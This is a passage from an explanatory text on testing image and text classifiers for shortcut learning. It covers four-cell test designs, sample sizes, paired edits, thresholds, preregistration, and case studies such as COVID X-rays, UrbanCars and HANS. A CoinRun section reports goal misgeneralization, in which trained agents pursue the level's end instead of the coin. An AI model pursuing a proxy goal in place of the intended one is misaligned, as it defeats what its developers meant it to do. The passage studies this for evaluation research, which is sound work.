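The invented gap of 58 points would be obvious from a couple of dozen cars. Interactions are much harder to detect, because calculating one uses all four rates and their errors add up. At the invented rates, detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 440 cars per cell.

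*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that does this calculation for any chosen gap. It was written to compare language models, but it needs only a table with one row per test item, so it would also work for the car test set.

### Ten photographs of one car

These calculations assume independent cases, which ten photographs of one car are not. If the answers for two photographs of the same car have a correlation of ρ, then *n* photographs, taken *m* to a car, are worth about

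*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 photographs of ten cars and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. The interval around 62% then widens from 52–71% to about 40–80%. If all ten answers for a car always agree, the 100 photographs are worth ten.

Grouping can make the standard error much larger in real tests. Miller examined reading tests for language models in which several questions concern the same passage. On one test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. On another it was only 1.1 times as large, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every test.

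A common remedy is to resample whole cars. A program draws cars at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the photographs of each car it draws. It recalculates the false-alarm rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Chandrahas includes this method, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to questions that appear in several paraphrases. But resampling can't make up for having too few cars. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling individual answers gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. On grouped questions, the only method that performed well at every size was a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups.

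Photographing more cars is simpler than taking more pictures of each car. Extra pictures of the same car reduce only the part of the error that varies from picture to picture. In a worked example by Miller, getting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds.

The photos should also come from many places. A hundred cars photographed in one supermarket car park give only one example of clutter, and a single red trolley shelter could cause most of the false alarms. Five cars in each of twenty car parks would test clutter in general much better.

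### Scoring edited pairs

Edited pictures come in pairs, so the developer can compare the classifier's answers for each car before and after the edit. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the answer changes. In another invented example, the developer takes 100 pictures of intact cars and replaces their clean backgrounds with clutter. The classifier called 4 of the cars "damaged" before the edit and 56 afterwards. Fifty-five answers changed to "damaged" and 3 changed the other way, so the flip rate is 58%.

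McNemar's test checks whether the changes go mainly in one direction. It ignores the 42 pairs whose answers stayed the same. If clutter made no difference to how often the classifier answers "damaged", a change in either direction would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With *b* changes one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which here is 52² / 58 = 46.6. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

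A placebo edit that gives the same cars a different clean background might change 6 answers to "damaged" and 4 the other way. The statistic is then 2² / 10 = 0.4, well within what chance would produce. With so few changes, an exact probability is better, and Chandrahas's software calculates one when there are fewer than 25 changes. Here it is about 75%, the chance that ten coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 6 to 4.

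McNemar's test checks whether an edit changes more answers in one direction than in the other, while the flip rate is the share of all answers that change. If an edit changed 30 of 100 answers in each direction, the McNemar statistic would be 0, but the flip rate would be 60%, which a developer would want to know.

The developer should also compare the two edited versions of each car directly, because a significant result for the clutter edit and a non-significant one for the placebo are not enough to show that their effects differ. If the classifier labels 52 cars "damaged" only in the clutter version and 2 only in the placebo version, McNemar's test gives 50² / 54 = 46.3, so the type of background matters beyond any effect of the editing.

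Pairing doesn't make the comparison more precise here. The net change of 52 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, and two separate sets of 100 cars with the same rates would have a margin of about 10. Pairing often helps because a car that is hard to judge is hard in both pictures, but the classifier called so few cars "damaged" at first that there was hardly any shared difficulty to cancel out. The reason to use pairs in this case is that both pictures show the same car, so differences between cars can't explain the change.

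### Contrast sets and consistency

An edited pair with a new background and an unchanged label shows whether the classifier ignores the background, but not whether it responds to damage. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends small changes that usually alter the correct answer. A contrast set is a group of such near-identical examples made from one original. The consistency score is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

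One task was to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The researchers changed "dogs" to "cats" in a sentence about two dogs facing each other, or replaced a photograph. The model, a good one for its time, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the changed examples, but its consistency was only 30.1%. The researchers also rewrote film reviews from negative to positive or the reverse. Another model scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the rewritten ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the rewritten reviews were not simply harder.

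The low consistency on the first task is partly a result of accuracy and group size. Each group had about three examples, counting the original. If a model's errors were spread at random, those two accuracies would produce a consistency of about 28%, close to the observed 30.1%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) therefore proposes comparing a model's consistency with the values that an equally accurate model could reach. Johnson and Marasović found that this comparison can change which of two models looks more consistent.

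For cars, a natural contrast set is one car in four versions: damaged and repaired, each in a clean and a cluttered place. If the invented rates came from 100 such groups, consistency could be no higher than 38%, because the classifier is right on only 38 of the intact cars in clutter. It could be as low as zero if the classifier was never right in both conflict cells for the same car. The four rates alone do not determine consistency, so the developer has to count the groups in which the classifier gets all four versions right.

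Consistency can't replace the four rates either. A classifier that relies only on clutter gets two of the four versions right every time, and so does one that calls every car damaged. Both have an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero, but only the first uses the background.

### Scores and the decision threshold

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 for "damaged" and compare it with a threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, an edit that raises the score from 0.05 to 0.45 leaves the answer the same, while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes it. Averaging the scores would count the first edit as a large effect and the second as a negligible one.

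Using scores can also reduce the number of photographs needed. Miller shows that rounding probabilities to yes or no triples their variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, if they are evenly spread between 0 and 1. In that case, a developer who used only the yes-or-no answers would need three times as many cars to estimate an average equally well. The reduction is small if nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, as they often are. Users get the yes-or-no answers, so the developer still needs a false-alarm rate.

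Changing the threshold changes all four rates. Suppose the developer in the invented example raises it until the classifier calls fewer cars damaged:

| Cell | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, clean | 4% | 1% |
| Undamaged, cluttered | 62% | 25% |
| Damaged, clean | 41% | 12% |
| Damaged, cluttered | 95% | 79% |

The false-alarm rate in cluttered places has fallen from 62% to 25%, but the classifier now misses 88% of the damaged cars in clean places, up from 59%. The average effect of clutter is still about 46 points, but the interaction has gone from −4 to +43, although the network and its scores are the same. An interaction in the classifier's answers may therefore come from the threshold and be weak evidence of how the network combines the two cues.

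The area under the curve, the measure behind the Spurious ImageNet scores, depends only on how a classifier ranks damaged cars against undamaged ones, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Weng and colleagues used it to check networks in which they had planted a shortcut. The heart network with the strongest shortcut scored 0.98 on X-rays where pacemakers and enlarged hearts were correlated as in training, but only 0.58 on a balanced set. The network trained on balanced data scored 0.72 and 0.73 on the same two sets. They treat a fall in the score only as an indication of a shortcut, because it doesn't identify the cue responsible. If pacemakers tend to appear alongside text markers on the X-rays, either could have caused the fall.

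### What to fix before looking

A developer who sees the results first can nearly always find a threshold, a subset of cars or a definition of clutter that makes the classifier pass. A written plan prevents this. For the car test it might state the following:

- The test has four cells with 100 cars each, one photograph per car, from at least 20 places of each type. The developer stops at 100 whatever the results look like.
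- The threshold is the one that the classifier will have in use.
- The smallest gap that matters is 10 points, both for the rise in false alarms from clean to cluttered places and for the fall in detected damage from cluttered to clean ones.
- The test counts only if the classifier is right on at least 90% of the cars in each agreement cell. Otherwise the new photographs probably differ from the training data in some other important way.
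- The clutter hypothesis passes if the 95% intervals for both gaps lie wholly above 10 points. If either interval lies wholly below 10 points, the result refutes the hypothesis. Anything else is undecided.

In the invented data, the gap in false alarms is 58 points (interval about 47 to 67), and the gap in detected damage is 54 points (interval about 42 to 64). Both gaps are far above the limit.

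The undecided result is necessary because a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes in advance how small a difference has to be to count as no difference. It adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance. The developer of the car classifier could split the photographs from clean places into two random halves and run the same analysis on them. If random halves often show a "significant" gap, something is wrong with the analysis.

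The plan should also list every comparison. A developer who tests for clutter, age, file traces, dirt and weather, each at the 5% level, has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and none of the cues matters. Holm's method, which Chandrahas's software applies, corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the five *p*-values to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on. The developer should label each photograph for dirt, weather and type of place before running the classifier, because categories that people invent after seeing the errors are less reliable. Gardner and colleagues give similar advice about labelling edits in advance.

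Writing the plan can also show that a test is too small to be worth running. With 30 intact cars in each type of place, the interval for the gap in false alarms would reach about 11 points even if the classifier got every car right. Under the 10-point rule, that is too high to refute the clutter hypothesis.

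## What a failure or a pass shows

Under the written plan, the invented results support the clutter hypothesis, because false alarms rose from 4% of intact cars in clean places to 62% in cluttered ones. The developer would now like to conclude that the classifier relies on clutter. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. A classifier that relies on clutter will call many intact cars in cluttered places damaged.
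2. This classifier calls 62% of them damaged.
3. So this classifier relies on clutter.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps alone, because something other than clutter could cause the same false alarms. The developer also has to assume that nothing else in the photographs would make so many false alarms likely. The test's controls are meant to support that assumption.

### Other explanations for the false alarms

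| Other explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier calls anything unfamiliar damaged | Intact cars in tidy places unlike those in the training data | Few false alarms |
| Phone files resemble those of the wreck collection | The same phone at a bare wall, and recompressed stock photographs | Few false alarms in either |
| The cars in cluttered places are older | The same cars in both kinds of place | The gap remains |
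| Some of the "intact" cars are damaged | A second inspection of a random sample | Far fewer damaged cars than false alarms |
| The threshold is too low | Damaged cars in clean places | The classifier misses many of them |

Wrong labels can explain no more false alarms than there are damaged cars in the cell. If inspectors recheck 50 of the 100 cars and find no damage, probably fewer than 6% of the cars are damaged, so wrong labels could explain at most about 6 of the 62 false alarms.

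A low threshold can't be the whole problem either, because the classifier would then miss few damaged cars, and it misses 59% of those in clean places.

Some controls reduce how much of the difference another explanation could account for, but don't rule it out. Suppose the same intact cars produce 12% false alarms in an empty sports hall. Unfamiliarity might then account for about 8 of the 58 percentage points between clean and cluttered places, leaving about 50 for clutter if the two effects add. Using the same cars in both places doesn't rule out reflections, so the developer still needs the photographs taken with the pallets behind the camera.

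### Three conclusions that need different evidence

The easiest conclusion to establish is that the classifier doesn't reliably follow the intended rule. To show this, the developer needs only correctly labelled photographs that the classifier gets wrong too often. A false-alarm rate of 62% is enough, whether the cause is clutter, reflections or dirt. That rate may also be all a garage needs to know to decide against the software.

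The developer can conclude that the classifier responds to the background only by comparing pictures that differ in little else, such as photos of the same car in two places or an edit and its placebo.

Showing that the background is the main cause of the errors is harder still. Another classifier might raise false alarms on 30% of intact cars at a bare wall and on 40% of the same cars in a yard. The background affects its output, but roughly three-quarters of its false alarms in the yard would have occurred at the wall too.

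The share of false alarms that clutter accounts for also depends on where people use the classifier. In the main example, clutter accounts for 58 of every 62 false alarms in cluttered places. Suppose a dealer photographs 950 intact cars in a clean bay and 50 in a crowded yard. The classifier would raise 38 false alarms in the bay and 31 in the yard, and clutter would account for only about 29 of the 69.

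### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that several of these teams had taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, as Sriuma did with cars. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), they investigated whether the networks recognised the disease or the source.

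They rebuilt the usual training set from two public collections, one with 408 positive X-rays gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the other with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from one hospital. They used only frontal, mostly upright views and kept each patient's images in the same split.

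The team trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network used in earlier COVID-19 studies, on each dataset. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team eventually audited hundreds of models to allow for small differences in how people build and train them.

The networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their performance on the Spanish images. The measure was the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5, so they presumably lost half of their score above 0.5. The networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on images from it and poorly on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer because its images came from one region, but its two collections still differed in their hospitals and dates.

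The team tested some other possible causes of the drop on new data. Very flexible networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models showed the same drop. The meaning of "positive" also differed between the two sources. X-rays from scientific articles probably show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The drop remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

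DeGrave and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation for the drop, but the drop didn't show which ones. To find candidates, they used heatmaps, which sometimes marked the lungs but also marked the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows, and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. They also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as it should if it had picked up real signs of disease, and it also changed the letters and the borders. The classifiers reliably switched their answers on these images, but because the generator changed several things at once, the switches couldn't show how much each one mattered.

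The team then changed one cue at a time. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million on the negative X-ray (a rise of 13.85 in natural log odds) and divided them by about 280 on the positive one (a fall of 5.63). For comparison, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported *p*-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much and that only four raised the negative one's odds more.

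In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did.

These edits are good evidence that the networks responded to the markers and to the patient's position. Markers from another X-ray of the same class would have been a stricter control than random patches, few of which contain lettering. The figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

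The team also found that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on outside images as well as on their own, and the difference in patient position appeared in both datasets. A network could therefore classify some outside images correctly without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude from this and the halved performance that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but it is the least secure of their findings, because differences between X-ray machines could also have made real signs harder to recognise. In that case, shortcuts would not explain all of the drop in performance.

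The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, reports that at least one faulty model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. According to Physics World, the team advises that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. For cars, every junkyard, garage and car park would have to supply photos of both damaged and intact ones.

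### Why a classifier may pass

Suppose instead that the classifier raised only three false alarms on the 100 intact cars in clutter and found nearly all the damage in clean places. It may have learned to look for damage, or the car parks may have been too tidy to mislead it. To check whether they were too tidy, the developer can train a second network just to tell junkyards from showrooms and run it on the test photographs. If it classifies many of the car parks as showrooms, the pass is weak evidence that the first classifier learned to look for damage.

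A small test can also miss a real fault, and so can a test that records only the classifier's answers and not its scores.

The hardest case to notice is a pass that depends on another shortcut. If all the undamaged cars in the car parks are new, a classifier that treats both background clutter and a car's age as signs of damage may still get them right because their newness outweighs the clutter.

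### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The team cut cars out of the Stanford Cars collection and pasted each one onto an urban background, such as an alley, or a country one, such as a forest road. They also added an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to the right of each car.

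In training, the background and the object each matched the car in 95% of the pictures, independently of each other. Both cues matched in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one was reversed in 9.5%, and both were in only 0.25%. The test set had equal numbers of each combination.

Li and colleagues compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights each combination by its frequency in training. They also report three gaps, which are the drops in accuracy when the background, the object or both are reversed. The table lists accuracies calculated from these gaps for a ResNet-50 after several kinds of training. "Balanced" means the team discarded training pictures until every combination of car type and the named cue was equally common.

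| Training | In-distribution | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

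A developer who tested an ordinarily trained classifier by reversing only the background would see 82.3% accuracy and might think the problem moderate. When the accompanying object was reversed too, accuracy fell to 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In the background test, that object had still matched the car, which prevented many of the errors.

Balancing the training pictures by background removed the background gap, but accuracy with a reversed object fell from 86.4% to 56.2%. Balancing by object had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Balancing by both cues avoided the problem but greatly reduced accuracy, probably because so few training pictures remained. Only about ten of the 4,000 pictures in each class had both cues reversed, so the balanced set would have had about 80 pictures.

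The team's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did best. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture, and another layer to estimate how much weight each of those layers should get for a new picture. The developer has to know in advance which shortcuts the edited pictures should target.

### How shortcuts add up

Alavi explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with a simplified mathematical model. Each cue counts for one answer or the other, with a strength that depends on how often it agrees with the label in training. If that share is ρ, the strength is

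*s* = ln( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

The model classifies a picture by adding the strengths of the cues that favour the right answer and subtracting the strengths of those that favour the wrong one. It is right if the total is above zero. Retraining on pictures in which a cue varies at random reduces that cue's strength to zero and leaves the other strengths unchanged.

One of Alavi's numerical examples fits the car case if we rename its cues. In the renamed version, with approximate strengths in brackets, visible damage agrees with the label in 80% of training pictures (1.4), clutter in 95% (2.9), age in 88% (2.0) and file traces in 60% (0.4). The table gives the totals for four intact cars whose bodywork favours the right answer, so a positive total means the model correctly answers "undamaged".

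| Intact car | Ordinary training | Clutter randomised | Clutter and age randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, cluttered place, stock-like file | +0.8 | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| Old, clean place, stock-like file | +2.7 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Old, clean place, wreck-like file | +1.9 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Old, cluttered place, wreck-like file | −4.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

After ordinary training, clutter is the model's strongest cue, yet it still classifies the new car in the cluttered place correctly, because 1.4 + 2.0 + 0.4 is more than 2.9. The model would therefore pass a test made up of such cars.

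Randomising clutter then causes a new error. The old car in the clean place had a total of 1.4 + 2.9 − 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.7. The clean background outweighed the car's age, and without its 2.9 the total falls to −0.2. In general, randomising a cue makes a right answer wrong when the cue favoured that answer and the total was no larger than the cue's strength.

The lowest total still rises with each repair, from −4.0 to −1.0 to +1.0. Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls when another cue is randomised. The developer also doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because once clutter and age are gone, damage (1.4) outweighs the file traces (0.4) in every combination.

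The UrbanCars results fit this account quite well. If balancing by background stops the network from using the background, its accuracy with the object reversed should be the same whether or not the background is also reversed. The two accuracies are 56.2% and 56.8%. After balancing by object, the corresponding figures are 32.9% and 30.7%.

Li and colleagues take a wider gap as a sign that the network relies more on the other shortcut. In Alavi's model, that shortcut is exactly as strong as before, but the network has lost a cue that used to outweigh it. The last accuracy column of the UrbanCars table, which covers pictures with both cues reversed, helps to distinguish these explanations. Balancing by background raised that accuracy from 28.4% to 56.8%, which can happen without the network relying more on the object. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, lowered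 it to 10.1%. Losing a helpful cue can't explain that drop, because neither cue was helping on those pictures, so the network probably did rely more on the background after CutMix.

Real networks follow the rule only approximately. In a test with bird photographs, Alavi used the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a reversed background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%. In another test, a network classified cats and dogs in pictures with four planted cues. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. But accuracy fell by 8.5 points in groups where every reversed cue had already been randomised, although the rule predicted no loss there. Alavi attributes this to pictures in which the network got the animal wrong and the other cues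 had been correcting its answer.

The side effect was larger with eight planted cues. Randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were reversed. A developer who corrects a classifier's reliance on clutter should therefore retest it on old cars in clean places, even if it used to get them right.

### Testing again after a repair

Sriuma's suggested remedies were to crop each picture to the car or to remove the background. A developer might try ten versions of these remedies and keep the one with the fewest false alarms on the 100 test cars. If all ten have a true false-alarm rate of 20% and their errors are independent, the chosen version will show a rate of about 14% on average. Adding the misclassified pictures to the training data is worse, because the network can memorise them. Even if the developer adds new photographs from the same car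 parks instead, the network can learn to associate a particular trolley shelter with intact cars.

If the repaired classifier fails on the original test set again, the repair hasn't worked. A pass is weak evidence that it has, because the developer chose the repair to make the classifier pass that set.

Ordinary validation data may contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so they can't show whether the classifier learned the object. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different score. Its method generates edits that change a classifier's answer, and a "teacher", either a person or another model, judges whether each edit changed the feature that should determine the label. If it didn't, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label. The paper then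 chooses among the retrained versions by the share of new edits that the teacher accepts. This is a sensible way to choose a version. But the final test should use neither the teacher nor the image generator, because both also guided the retraining and the score won't reflect anything they both overlook.

Swapping backgrounds can work well even when the training data contain no conflict pictures, which is nearly Sriuma's situation. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small network to find the object, filled the hole it left in the background, and pasted objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. On Waterbirds, they marked the birds by hand in only 287 pictures. When they removed every training picture with a mismatched background, a classifier trained the ordinary way scored 33.4% in the worst group, while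 one trained with their method scored about 92%. But the test birds in Waterbirds are also pasted onto their backgrounds, so a car classifier trained on pasted cars would still need to be tested on ordinary photographs.

Each repair can leave its own shortcuts, and the fresh cells should target them. Cropping to a box around the car still leaves the ground around the wheels, the view through the windows and the reflections on the doors. The classifier may also use the shape of the box if wrecks produce unusual ones, and the crop may cut off a hanging bumper. The developer therefore needs intact cars on rubble and close to other vehicles, and damaged cars in clean places with the damage near the edge of the box.

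When backgrounds have been swapped, the classifier may recognize a damaged car by its ragged outline. The developer should take new photos of intact and damaged cars, each in both everyday settings and the settings where damaged cars are usually photographed, and run the classifier on the unedited images.

Neither repair changes the car's own pixels, so the car's age and any trace of image resolution can still predict the label. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a similar case, a system by Bassi and Attux that outlined the lungs before classifying the X-ray. Its heatmaps marked areas that radiologists also considered important, but the results still showed a bias from the databases. For cars, age and resolution can be tested with old intact cars in clean places, recent damaged cars, and stock photographs recompressed to resemble the wreck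 collection.

All of these pictures should show cars and places that played no part in the repair. The easiest way to get them is to photograph twice as many places at the start and set half of the pictures aside, unseen, until the repaired classifier is final.

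## The same design for text models, agents and internal probes

The four-cell table requires only a label, a cue that correlated with the label in training, and cases where one appears without the other. Researchers have built such cases for models that compare sentences, agents that play games, models that answer questions about pictures, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

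### HANS

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Many models learn it from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models check whether the hypothesis repeats the premise's words instead of whether the premise implies it. They described three such shortcuts and counted how many MNLI training pairs support each one and how many go against it.

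| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is ... | Pair for which this is wrong | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

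Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they seem, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could get those right by learning another shortcut, based on negation.

The 2,419 pairs in the top row make up only 0.6% of the training set, so the shortcuts as written can't explain a high score on MNLI. The models probably learned something looser, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment, with full overlap as the extreme case.

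McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS, from sentence templates. Each shortcut gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong one on five others. Each template generates 1,000 sentence pairs, so each shortcut has 5,000 pairs in an agreement cell and 5,000 in a conflict cell.

Templates made it easier to rule out other explanations for a model's answers. A model might reject "The book read the student" just because it is absurd, so the team chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order. A model might also fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" because its training data only used "believed" with a noun as its object, so the team used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each grammatical pattern the templates need.

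Four models of different design, all trained on MNLI, were nearly always right on HANS examples where the shortcuts give the right answer. Where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, most scores were under 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models were not answering "entailment" to everything, since they scored 67% to 84% on MNLI. That check is needed because every HANS hypothesis repeats words from its premise, so always answering "entailment" would produce the same pattern.

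The strongest of the four was BERT, a language model trained on a large body of general text and then on MNLI. Averaged over templates, it scored about 16% on the lexical overlap conflict pairs, 4% on the subsequence ones and 16% on the constituent ones. It got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right, but half of those with a clause after a word like "if" or "unless". Averaging a false-alarm rate for cars over many kinds of cluttered place could hide differences just as large.

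McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the conflict pairs were simply harder. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty doesn't explain why the models' errors were concentrated in one half.

The team then added 30,000 new sentence pairs from the same templates to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. The models might only have memorised the templates, so the team retrained them with some templates left out. BERT did well on some of the omitted templates. In one run, it was right on every pair like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, but on only 3% of pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran",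 where it does. It had gone from mostly accepting such clauses as implied to nearly always rejecting them.

### Later language models on HANS

Fine-tuning on MNLI still produces the fault. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the lexical overlap conflict pairs. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains against them raised the second score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned on plain text, answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS, where that is the correct label for half the pairs, so their accuracy was at most 55.3%.

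The case against these models rests on the counts of supporting and contradicting pairs in MNLI. Nobody has counted such pairs in the training data of a chat model that answers from a prompt, so the case against it is much weaker. HANS has also been public since 2019, so a newer model may have been trained on its sentences, which makes a high score weak evidence that the model follows the intended rule.

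*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests newer models differently, by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs from inference pairs. The table shows what share of each model's above-chance performance on MNLI remained after the deletion.

| Model | Score on whole sentences | Kept without nouns | Kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 87.8% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
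| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

The three prompted models lost more than the fine-tuned one, which suggests that they depend more on the missing words. But these scores, like those for the plant pictures that showed only background, don't show which cues a model uses when the sentence is whole.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going to the end of the level required the same moves. To separate the two goals, they tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and went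 to the end.

The coin is often on the agent's route, so an agent can collect it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, shows why a baseline is necessary. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent being better at dodging monsters and lava.

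An agent can also miss the coin because it plays badly. Langosco and colleagues measured this by counting how often the agents died or got stuck on levels with the coin in its usual place. These levels serve the same purpose as the agreement cells in the car test.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than go right. The team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

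The critic, the part of the same program that estimates future reward to guide training, had learned something different. It gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall. In 950 images from the game, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. A developer who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied quite widely. The number of conflict cases that fixes the fault in one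 task may therefore not be enough in another.

### SpuriVerse

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and they are trained on too much data for anyone to label every cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. It then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might have caused, and human annotators accepted 194. In one example, a person is walking with ski poles and a model answers that the person is skiing.

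The team checked each suspected cue by using an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the cue if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the pictures without it. This left 124 cues, each with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain it.

Both sets of pictures came from the same generator, so a difference in source can't explain a gap between them, but ten pictures are too few for a 30-point rule. If a cue had no effect and a model had a 50% chance of getting each picture right, it would still show a 30-point gap about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, about a third of harmless cues would pass the rule. Some of the 124 could therefore be false positives.

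The table gives scores from the 2025 paper for some of the 15 models tested. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
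| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

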